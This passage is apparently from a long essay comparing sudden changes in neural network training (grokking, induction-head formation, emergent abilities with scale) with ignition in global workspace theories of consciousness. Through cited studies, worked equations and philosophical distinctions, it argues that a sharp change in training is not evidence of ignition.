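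Other researchers disagree about whether there is a barrier. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, Rubin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the barrier is a shortage of suitable weight settings between the memorising and generalising solutions. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a barrier and found none. They compare grokking to glass, which can stay disordered for a very long time as it slowly approaches equilibrium. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), which builds on their work, reports that far more weight settings generalise than memorise, and that there is no bottleneck between the two. Standard training still spends a long time among the rarer memorising settings.

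*Singular learning theory*, a mathematical theory of models in which many weight settings do the same thing, offers a way to measure how much room a solution takes up. Consider all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. If λ is 1, a tolerance ten times stricter leaves a tenth of the volume; if λ is 3, it leaves only a thousandth. The theory then ranks solutions by their free energy, where lower is better:

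F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the average loss on them. A memorising solution and a generalising one both fit the training data, so the first term is nearly the same for both, and the solution with the smaller λ is preferred. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive formulas for λ in small networks and describe grokking as a move from a solution with a higher λ to one with a lower λ. In their account, λ determines which solution is preferable, but when the network reaches it depends on the training process.

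So far, singular learning theory has had little success predicting when networks grok. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53 and tested whether the change in free energy predicted how long they took to grok. Among the 168 that grokked, the relation ran in the expected direction but explained little of the variation. In a second task, its direction depended on the method used to detect transitions. The test was based on a law from chemistry that uses the height of the barrier between the start and end states, but Lakkapragada had only the difference in free energy between them.

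These accounts largely agree that the generalising solution is the better one well before the network reaches it. They differ on whether the delay comes from a barrier, a slow drift through a vast space, or the time it takes to build a circuit and clear away the memorised answers. Varying the noise in standard grokking tasks would be one way to decide between them. Ersoy and Wiesner predict that the logarithm of the delay grows in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, and the circuit account does not require this.

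### How an induction head works

Grokking occurs mostly in small networks trained on artificial tasks, but induction heads form in ordinary language models. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the opening paragraph of a *Harry Potter* novel, which mentions the Dursleys repeatedly. The model processes "Dursleys" in pieces, the last two of which are "urs" and "leys". When the model reaches "urs" for the second time, A is "urs" and B is "leys".

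Two attention heads in different layers produce the prediction. The head in the earlier layer always attends to the previous token, so at the first "leys" it adds information to the residual stream that the preceding token was "urs". The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the second "urs", its query matches keys that encode "urs" as the preceding token, including the key at the first "leys". The head attends to that position and copies "leys" from it, which raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

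The induction head searches for something that the other head has written, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to form one. The mechanism works whatever A and B are, so Olsson and colleagues tested for it with random tokens. They gave a model a random sequence twice and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one last time and made that token more likely. The rule can also make predictions worse. In the paragraph, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter" does, and models became worse at predicting "Potter" after induction heads formed.

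In a trained model, the two heads do this in every forward pass on text that contains a repetition. Because the procedure is in their weights and the tokens come from the text, the model can start to copy a new name after it has occurred only once.

### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Their in-context learning score is the difference between a model's loss early and late in a text. It rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A score of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. The score then stayed at about that level until the end of training, and it was nearly the same for models of very different sizes.

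When induction heads form, the overall loss curve has a bump, a brief period in which the loss falls more steeply than just before or after. In large models, this period covers perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of training. The curve averages over many thousands of tokens, and most new abilities, such as arithmetic, change that average far too little to show up. Models with a single layer had no bump and no induction heads, and never gained much in-context learning.

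Things that happen at the same time need not cause each other, so the researchers also intervened. In one experiment, they changed the attention mechanism so that each head could mix the key at a position *j* with the key from the position before:

k′(j) = m · k(j) + (1 − m) · k(j−1)

Each head learned its own value of *m* between 0 and 1. With this change, a head can find "the token after the last A" without help from an earlier layer. As predicted, models with one layer now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In another experiment, the researchers switched off individual heads in trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads.

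The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not switch off heads in their largest models. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for these models, so events that seem simultaneous may have happened at different points in training. They suggest that the models may learn something more general in this window, such as how to combine computations from different layers, which would produce both induction heads and other forms of in-context learning.

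*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a cleaner case in a two-layer model. The model had to choose the correct label from two that appeared in its input. It first learned to pick one of the two at random. Then the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as the induction heads formed. Cutting the direct route from the first layer's heads to the output barely changed the model's accuracy of 99.99 per cent, which suggests that the induction heads in the second layer produced the answer.

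As in grokking, the control variable is the amount of training. The weights of a few attention heads change, and the model's ability to use the text in its context improves suddenly.

### Induction heads in larger models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) studies these events again in three public models that each use about a billion weights per token. Pythia 1B belongs to the family that Biderman and colleagues trained for such studies. The other two, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, share a body of training text that differs from Pythia's. OLMoE has 7 billion weights but, as a *mixture of experts*, uses only some of them for each token. Xu examined up to ten checkpoints of each model and counted a head as an induction head if it gave the right earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as an even spread would.

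About two-thirds of the heads in each model's final induction circuit had appeared by 6 billion training tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 41 billion in OLMoE, all within the first 2 per cent of training. The final circuits contain only three or four heads, so one head changes these fractions a lot. Pythia's timing fits the window that Olsson and colleagues found. Its strongest induction head gave the right token 4 times as much attention as an even spread would at 1.1 billion training tokens, and 172 times as much at 6.3 billion. Xu's sample has no checkpoint in between, so the rise may have been sudden or steady. OLMoE's induction heads had already formed by its earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens.

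Xu also measured how much each head's output varied across inputs. For the same head in Pythia, this measure rose tenfold between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, when the head still showed no sign of the induction pattern. The head was evidently changing well before its score on the eventual task changed, much as Nanda's addition circuit grew during the plateau.

### A later transition to attention sinks

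Many heads in a trained language model are *attention sinks*, which direct a large share of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. On a single input, such a head brings little information from the rest of the text to the current position. In the two models that share training text, Xu found that sinks became widespread long after induction heads appeared, although researchers have sometimes treated the two changes as parts of the same development. OLMo had at least three induction heads by 23 billion training tokens, but sinks did not make up half of its heads until 264 billion. In OLMoE, the corresponding figures were 20 and 419 billion.

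The share of heads that were sinks rose sharply in OLMo and gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. In OLMo, it jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. In Pythia, it was 11 per cent at 6 billion tokens, 46 per cent at 80 billion and 58 per cent at the end of training. In OLMoE, it rose from 4 per cent at 20 billion tokens to 42 per cent at 104 billion and 76 per cent at the end.

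The sinks in OLMo could have multiplied steadily rather than suddenly, because the two checkpoints on either side of the jump are 70,000 gradient steps apart. OLMo and OLMoE had the same training text, which suggests that the difference between them comes from the models' design. But Xu had only one training run of each and could not check whether another run of OLMo would show the same jump.

### The heads change while the ability remains

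A model's set of induction heads can change after the first ones form, although Olsson's account could suggest otherwise. Xu compared the first heads to pass the test in each model with those in the final circuit. Of the heads in either group, only about a third were in both: 33 per cent in Pythia and OLMo, and 29 per cent in OLMoE. In OLMo, the overlap is low only because new heads joined. In the other two models, strong early heads also lost the pattern. The two strongest in OLMoE fell from about 160 times the even share of attention, one to 3 times that share and the other to the even share itself.

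Xu removed some of these heads to test whether they still mattered. In Pythia, removing a group of early induction heads soon after they had formed lowered the model's accuracy on the test sequences by ten percentage points. Removing them at the end of training, when they had turned into attention sinks, made no difference. In OLMoE, one of the two strongest early heads had switched to attending to the previous A instead of the B that followed it. Removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by three percentage points, when the model's final accuracy was only 4 or 5 per cent.

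Finding the previous A is one of the steps in predicting B, so this head was still part of the circuit but had a different role. Because Xu's attention test does not count such heads, the one-third overlap understates how much of the early circuit survives. In Pythia, by contrast, the early heads that lost the pattern were no longer part of the circuit, and other heads did the copying.

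## Emergent abilities: sharp changes across model scale

Induction heads form within one network during training, but the best-known sudden changes in AI research appear on plots of performance against model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On their plots, performance stays close to chance up to a certain model size and then rises well above chance, which they describe as a phase transition.

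### Arithmetic and word meanings

BIG-Bench is a public collection of more than 200 tests for language models. One of them covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion weights, when their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but their scores rose only at 68 billion weights. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports scores for three-digit addition alone of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion.

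Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing when given a single worked example. Its developers thought the model's design or training objective might be at fault. The version of Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights later did better than guessing, without the design changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

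Wei and colleagues expect models with better training data to gain the same abilities at smaller sizes, so they do not regard the size at which an ability appears as a fixed property of the task.

Each point on a plot of emergent abilities is a separate model, so no single network undergoes the jump. The GPT-3 with 13 billion weights, for example, was trained from scratch rather than grown from a smaller GPT-3. The steepness of the line between two points depends partly on which sizes the developers chose to train. In early 2023, outside researchers could use GPT-3 models of four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many weights as the next largest.

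### Thirty tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Under *exact-match* scoring, an answer earns a point only if every token in it is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer has *k* tokens, then

accuracy ≈ p^k

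The table applies this to an answer of 30 tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Answers with all 30 right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

If the four rows were four models of increasing size, the exact-match scores would stay near the floor and then rise sharply. The last step, from 21 to 74 per cent, would come from a gain of only four percentage points in per-token accuracy. A researcher who counted wrong tokens instead would see steady progress in the same answers.

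The per-token probability itself tends to improve smoothly with size. Average loss usually falls as a power of the number of weights *N*, and the probability of the right token is e^(−loss). Substituting this into the formula gives

accuracy ≈ exp(−k · (N/c)^α),

where *c* is a constant and α is negative. This curve has no break anywhere, but for long answers it looks like a step. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true.

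Small test sets add to the effect. A model that gets 0.1 per cent of answers right will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times out of ten, and so appear to lack the ability altogether.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of these predictions on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of tokens that had to be changed, added or deleted to correct each answer. A larger test set showed that even the smallest model did better than chance.

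More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The second rule gives a point when the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, so on a two-way choice, a rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from zero to one. On tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump under this rule, the jump disappeared under the *Brier score*, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

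Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps by changing how they measured performance. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the error fell steadily as network size increased. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the curve resembled published curves for emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that language models can have emergent abilities, and claim only that some of the reported ones are artefacts. The difference between models also still matters in practice, since someone who needs a correct 30-token answer will find a model that succeeds 74 per cent of the time far more useful than one that succeeds 4 per cent of the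 time. The exact-match argument undermines the inference from a steep curve to a sudden change in how the models work.

### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same text and tested their checkpoints on twelve tasks. At the same loss, models of different sizes performed about equally well. On eight tasks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects), a similar exam in Chinese, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese.

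For the two exams, the researchers repeated the analysis with continuous measures. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier because the models were becoming less confidently wrong, without learning to pick the right answer. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75, and the models did no better than this until they reached the threshold. The earlier improvement therefore does not support Schaeffer and colleagues.

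Du and colleagues therefore have good evidence of a threshold, but performance climbs gradually once the loss is below 2.2, so the threshold is a bend in the curve rather than a leap. Unlike the plots of Wei and colleagues, theirs can show a single network crossing the threshold during training, because the loss falls as a model trains. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

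Some tasks have a minimum model size for the simpler reason that they need a certain number of layers. A standard transformer needs two layers to form an induction head, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task with a similar requirement. Models with too few layers cannot solve it at a given level of difficulty, whichever metric is used. Real size thresholds therefore exist, but this does not establish that they caused the published jumps in performance on arithmetic or exam questions.

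### The same network trained 200 times

Most plots of performance against model size include only one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Each run used a different random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did so badly.

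As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but a researcher with one run per size could still see a jump. If the share of successes at four increasing sizes were 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, the most likely sequence of single results would be fail, fail, succeed, succeed. Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave a sudden jump with size and others gave nearly a straight line.

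They also found a more abrupt change. Networks with one or two layers never learned to handle the longer numbers, while some runs with three layers were highly successful. There was a real minimum size, but a plot of typical results would have placed it much higher, at the size where most runs succeeded.

The researchers also scored each run by a continuous measure, its largest loss on any single token of the answer. The two clusters remained, so they did not come from exact-match scoring.

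Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so for a more realistic case the researchers used a pretrained one, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the text, one cluster of runs scored near zero and another scored 25 per cent or more. Guessing among the four options gives 25 per cent, so the runs near zero had failed to learn to reply in the multiple-choice format. A model three times as large learned the format in all 80 runs on the same mixture. The runs of each model began with the same pretrained layers, so they are less independent than the runs on addition.

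Zhao's histograms look much like those from Sergent's listeners, whose responses to a sound near the threshold also fell into two clusters. The formula for the extra variance at an even split, p(1 − p)d², applies to both. But for the listeners, *p* is the share of trials on which one brain ignited, and the next sound could put the same brain in the other state. In Zhao's experiments, *p* is the share of training runs that succeeded, and a network in the low cluster stays there however many sums it receives, unless someone trains it further. Zhao and colleagues therefore found two kinds of trained network. Their result is not evidence about whether a single network has two states while it runs.

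### Why larger models succeed more often

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connect these results to sudden changes during training. They examined ten training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one test, the model received a sequence from 1 to 9 and then the same sequence up to 8, so the next token should have been 9.

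The probability a model assigned to "9" stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because this probability is continuous, exact-match scoring cannot explain the jump. The jump came at different times in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models. All runs at the two largest sizes showed it by the end of training, but some runs at smaller sizes never did.

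To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint from just before a leap and forced some of its attention heads to attend to the same tokens as they did just after the leap. Changing 16 heads this way gave the earlier checkpoint most of the missing ability. The 16 included a head that attends to the previous token and a head that copies, which together make up an induction circuit.

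A plot of final performance against size would therefore show which networks' performance had jumped by the time training stopped. Longer training might have moved the threshold to a smaller size. This explanation fits copying and similar tasks in fairly small models, but it is still unknown whether it also applies to exam questions or multi-step arithmetic. The checkpoints were up to a thousand steps apart, so the jumps may have been less abrupt than they look.

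### The debate in 2026

Researchers have not settled how many emergent abilities are genuine. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents their suddenness as contested. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier studies that well-chosen metrics remove some, but not all, of the irregularity in how abilities change with model size. They cite a finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve predictably. This matches *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), in which 28 of 46 tasks did not follow a regular trend. Sudden breakthroughs were only one of five kinds of irregularity. On other tasks, performance got worse with size, changed direction, fluctuated or showed no trend.

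Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9 per cent brought a model with 4 million weights close to its best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent for a model with 134 million. The researchers had to try dozens of settings at each size to see a regular relation between size and loss, and 256 to measure it accurately. They studied loss rather than particular abilities, but the same problem could make a small model seem unable to do something it could have learned with better settings.

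Krakauer and colleagues point out that in the study of complex systems, emergence requires a new and simpler description of the whole that still predicts what happens, but it does not require an abrupt change. For example, engineers can describe the flow of water by its pressure and total mass without tracking each molecule. A jump in a network's benchmark score does not establish emergence in this sense.

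In the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), Zhilin Zhao argues that a claim of emergence should specify which series of models it covers and what quantity the researchers measured. A jump might then turn out to come from the metric, the limited size of the models or the formation of a new mechanism, and the evidence so far suggests that all three occur.

### Could consciousness switch on at some size?

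The idea that consciousness might "switch on" once models are large enough treats it as an emergent ability. Suppose researchers devised a good test of conscious access, gave it to a series of language models, and found that only those with more than 100 billion weights passed. This sharp change could reflect a strict scoring rule, random variation between single training runs, or a minimum number of layers needed to pass. Even if the researchers ruled out the first two explanations, they would have found a difference between models. No model in the series would have gone from lacking access to having it, because each model has only one size.

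Such a plot would also not show whether a model has ignition. A model that passed might have access without ignition, if it made a content available gradually, in proportion to the strength of the input. Another might have a sharp threshold for some inputs but fail because it couldn't use the result in the way the test required. A smooth curve across sizes wouldn't count against ignition either, since every model in the series could have its own sharp threshold. To test for ignition, researchers would have to vary the input to a single model, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they blended two countries.

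## Why a sharp change in training is not an ignition

Ignition differs from the three sharp changes found in machine learning in what drives it, what it alters and how long the result lasts.

| | Ignition | Grokking | Induction-head formation | Emergent ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control variable | Strength of the stimulus | Training step | Training step | Model size |
| What changes | Activity | Weights across the network | Weights of a few attention heads | The whole network |
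| What stays fixed | The connections | Design and training examples | Design and source of training text | The test and, usually, the general design |
| How often it happens | Potentially at every new stimulus | Usually once in a training run | Usually once in a training run | Once in a series of models |
| Whether it reverses | Yes, usually within a second | Only through further training | Only through further training | Does not apply, since each model keeps its size |
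| Whether it selects a content | Yes | No | No | No |

Selecting a content means that one particular thing, such as a face or a vowel, wins out over its competitors. According to *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), Baars held that the winner needs both strong activation and positive feedback from the processors that receive it to stay in the workspace. A network that groks addition modulo 113 gains a method that works for all 12,769 pairs, rather than settling on one sum. An induction head comes closer to selection because it picks out one earlier token and copies what followed it. But it does this at run time, afresh for every text, and the gradient steps that formed the head did not select any particular token.

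A network can lose what it gained in training, as Pythia's early induction heads lost their pattern, but only if training continues. A grokked network whose weights are frozen will keep generalizing.

### The premises

The argument that evidence for one kind of change is not evidence for the other runs as follows.

1. Ignition is a change in a network's activity during one episode, while its connections stay fixed.
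2. Grokking and the formation of induction heads are changes in a network's weights, and an emergent ability is a difference between networks.
3. A network can change sharply in training without being able to ignite, and it can be able to ignite without ever having changed sharply in training.
4. Nothing that holds for neural networks in general makes either kind of change a reliable sign of the other.

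Neither a sharp change in training nor ignition is by itself evidence of the other.

The argument needs premise 4 because the conclusion does not follow from premise 3 alone. Smoke is neither necessary nor sufficient for fire, but it is still good evidence of fire, because fires usually produce it and few other things do. Premise 4 rules out a link of this kind, and it is the premise most open to challenge.

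Premise 1 comes from workspace theory itself. *The Ignition Index* (2026), a proposal for measuring ignition in language models, writes the theory's prediction as

P(ignition | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s − s₀)))

Here *s* is the strength of the stimulus on a scale from 0 to 1, s₀ is the threshold and β sets how steep the curve is. If s₀ is 0.5 and β is 20, a stimulus of strength 0.4 ignites the workspace on 12 per cent of trials and one of strength 0.6 on 88 per cent. Training could change either constant. If it lowered s₀ to 0.3, the stimulus of strength 0.4 would ignite the workspace on 88 per cent of trials. Activity would rise just as suddenly in each ignition whether training took one gradient step or a million to lower s₀.

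*The Ignition Index* also treats a low β as a sign of gradual build-up, but a very noisy system could produce a low β even if every trial were all-or-none, because the share of trials that end in ignition could still rise gently with the strength of the stimulus.

### One equation with a weight and an input

A recurrent network is one whose activity feeds back into itself. A single unit of such a network is enough to illustrate premise 3. If *x* is the unit's activity, then

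dx/dt = −x + tanh(wx + I)

The term −x makes activity decay. The unit feeds its activity back to itself with weight *w* and receives an external input *I*. The function tanh maps their sum to a value between −1 and 1, rising steeply around zero and levelling off at both ends. Training sets *w*, and each episode supplies its own *I*.

Activity comes to rest when dx/dt is zero, so every resting state satisfies

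I = artanh(x) − wx,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. From this follows the slope of the response, which is the amount by which resting activity changes for a small change in input:

dx/dI = 1 / (1/(1 − x²) − w)

If *w* is below 1, the denominator is always positive. The unit then has exactly one resting state for each input, and a stronger input always produces higher activity. The response is steepest at x = 0, where the slope is 1/(1 − w).

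If *w* is above 1, the resting state in the middle is unstable and there is a stable state on either side of it. Both stable states exist as long as the input is weak. As the input rises, the lower one meets the unstable state and disappears where 1 − x² = 1/w. For w = 1.5, this happens at x = −0.58, where the first formula gives an input of 0.21.

| *w* | Stable activity without input | Steepest slope | Inputs with two stable states |
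|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.25 | None |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | None |
| 1.05 | −0.37 or 0.37 | – | −0.007 to 0.007 |
| 1.5 | −0.86 or 0.86 | – | −0.21 to 0.21 |
| 2 | −0.96 or 0.96 | – | −0.53 to 0.53 |

*A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (Vecoven, Ernst and Drion, 2020) proves a matching result for a unit that updates in discrete steps. The unit has one stable state if the feedback strength is at most 1, and two for a limited range of inputs around zero if it is greater. This critical value of 1 is for tanh. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) gives 4 for the logistic function, which is a quarter as steep at its midpoint.

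Suppose that training has left *w* at 1.5 and that the unit is resting at −0.86 when an input of 0.5 arrives. The input removes the low resting state while it lasts, so activity climbs. If the input stops after 3 units of time, activity is still just below zero and falls back to −0.86. If it lasts 3.5 units, activity has already passed zero and continues to rise to 0.86 after the input stops. A slightly longer stimulus therefore produces a different outcome with the same weight. At *w* = 0.8, activity would rise under either stimulus and then fall back to zero.

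Suppose that a training run suddenly moves *w* from 0.2 to 0.8. The unit's resting response to a weak input of 0.05 rises from 0.06 to 0.23. If the rest of the network registers only activity above 0.2, the network starts passing a test that it used to fail, and its training curve shows a jump. The unit has become more sensitive, but it still has a single resting state for each input, and its response is still graded rather than all-or-none.

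In the opposite case, *w* drifts slowly from 0.9 to 1.1 over a million gradient steps. Along the way the unit acquires a second stable state, but no single step makes much difference. Just above *w* = 1, the two states are close together and coexist only for a tiny range of inputs. Starting from zero activity, the unit's response to an input of 0.01 grows from 0.10 at *w* = 0.9 to 0.30 at *w* = 1 and 0.54 at *w* = 1.1. Once *w* reaches 1.5, the unit responds in an all-or-none way to a wide range of inputs, yet its training curve need not contain a jump. This assumes that *w* moves at a steady pace, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

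A single unit is of course not a workspace. The equation captures the threshold and the persistence of ignition but leaves out the broadcast.

### A grokked adder and a network wired by hand

In larger networks, too, a sharp change in training and ignition can each occur without the other. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 went through one of the best-documented sharp changes in the field. It has one layer and produces its answer in a single forward pass, so it contains no loop in which activity could amplify and sustain itself. One could give it a blend of two numbers, as Gurnee and colleagues did with countries. If the network follows the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, the score of each possible answer would be a blend of that answer's two original scores, in the same proportions. At some point one answer would overtake the other as the highest-scoring,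 but no score would jump. This is a prediction from the algorithm, not a measurement. If it is right, the network grokked without gaining anything like ignition.

The converse case is a network that switches sharply at run time but never changed sharply in training. *Attractor networks* are good candidates. An attractor is a resting state that draws in nearby states, and an attractor network has several, each of which can serve as a memory. The classic example is the Hopfield network. Its simplest version, whose units take only two values, needs no training because one can calculate the weights directly from the patterns it will store, as Essex, Janson and colleagues note in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025).

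Take eight units and these two patterns:

A: + + + + − − − −

B: + − + − + − + −

The weight between any two units is the product of their values in A plus the product of their values in B. The network then updates one unit at a time, in random order. Each unit's new value is the sign of the weighted sum of the other units' values.

Patterns A and B differ in four units. If the network starts in A with one of these units changed to its value in B, it restores A. If three are changed, it settles into B. If two are changed, the outcome depends on which of the four it happens to update first, so the same starting point leads to A half the time and to B the other half, never to a mixture.

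This network has a threshold, selects one of two competing contents and sustains it. Nobody trained it, so it has no training curve that could contain a jump. It also has no specialised processors to broadcast to, so a strict workspace theorist would not call its behaviour ignition. Klatzmann and colleagues' simulated macaque cortex meets more of the requirements for ignition, and its connections did not come from training either.

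Observing ignition in a brain also doesn't tell us how its connections developed. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, the report of Sergent's listening experiment, attributes the all-or-none outcome to two-way connections within the workspace. An adult brain would ignite in the same way whether those connections had developed gradually or in spurts.

### What sets off the garage door

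The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), and the distinction fits this case well. A *triggering cause* is an event that the effect regularly follows. A *structuring cause* is whatever makes the triggering cause produce that effect. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and the programming are structuring causes.

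Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain the distinction with a garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The rising temperature bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and a motor opens the door. This explains why the door opened just then, but not why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner did it to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke.

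You can't work out how fast the door moves on a warm afternoon from whether an electrician took a minute or a week to make that connection. Inferring ignition from grokking is the same mistake as inferring from the electrician's quick work that the door opens suddenly.

Lockery and Stich also discuss Dretske's example of a rat that learns to press a lever when a light comes on. At first, the light produces a state in the rat's brain but does not make it press the lever. The rat sometimes presses the lever by chance while the light is on, and gets food when it does. Over many rewards, that brain state gradually comes to cause the movement. From then on, the light triggers a press within moments. Similarly, typing "9 + 110" into a grokked network triggers the answer 6, and training explains why the network gives that answer rather than a random one.

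Whether a cause is triggering or structuring depends on the effect being explained. If the effect is that a network grokked when it did, there may be a trigger, such as the noise in a batch of examples. Training is a structuring cause only in relation to the network's later answers. Dretske wanted to use the distinction to show how the meaning of a mental state can help explain behaviour. Lockery and Stich think that his account is a poor model of human thought, but the argument here needs only the distinction.

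### Conscious systems and conscious states

The two kinds of change are easy to confuse because "became conscious" can describe either a whole system or a single perception. The philosophers Rosenthal and Weisberg distinguish these uses in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*. A person or an animal has *creature consciousness* when it is awake and responsive. *State consciousness* is a property of individual perceptions, thoughts and feelings, and a subliminal perception lacks it. They distinguish both from being conscious *of* something, as when one sees or hears it. They say that a conscious creature may be in many mental states that are not conscious, and suggest that lizards and frogs may be awake without ever having a conscious state. Philosophers disagree about further distinctions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*,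 all accept the one between creatures and states.

Ignition concerns individual states. It is supposed to explain how one digit or one vowel became available for report. The participants in the masking experiment were awake the whole time, including when they missed the digit.

A claim that language models become conscious after enough training, or above some size, is about whether a system has the capacity for conscious access. This is not quite the same as creature consciousness, which is being awake. A person under anaesthetic is not awake, but her brain keeps its capacity for conscious states and will use it again when the drug wears off. Whether a particular content has gained access is a third question.

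In the simulation that Dehaene and Changeux describe in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, the capacity for ignition and ignition itself have separate control variables. The capacity depends on the long-range connections from higher areas to lower ones. When the researchers weakened these connections, a stimulus had to last longer to cause ignition, and beyond a critical point no stimulus could cause it.

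In Dehaene and Changeux's model, wakefulness depends on a current that represents the brain's arousal systems. As they increased this current, rhythmic activity appeared suddenly at a particular value. They regard this as the transition to an awake state. With a strong current, a stimulus of only 5 milliseconds could ignite the network. A weaker current required 15 milliseconds, and a still weaker one required more than 30. When the current was lower than that, even long and intense stimuli failed to ignite the network.

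With the connections and the current fixed, the outcome depended on the stimulus and on the network's activity when the stimulus arrived. Dehaene and Changeux presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times. The first wave of activity appeared on most trials, but the later activity was either strong and prolonged or absent, so the firing rates formed two clusters.

The transition to wakefulness is a sharp change in a running network's activity, with no change in its connections. It is not ignition, because it selects no content. It makes the network more responsive to stimuli in general, whereas ignition of one content blocks other stimuli. Anyone who finds a sudden change in a running model therefore still has to check whether the change selected a particular content.

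### Whether the shared mathematics matters

Ignition in the simulated cortex is a bifurcation, and so are some of the changes that learning produces. Essex and colleagues showed this in a continuous Hopfield network of 81 neurons. The network received six random patterns repeatedly and learned by a Hebbian rule, under which the weight between two neurons depends on how their activities match. For successive moments of learning, the researchers held the weights fixed and calculated the network's resting states. At first there was only one. At time 6.5, during the first pattern, it became unstable and two stable states replaced it. There were four by time 22.9 and eight by time 36.

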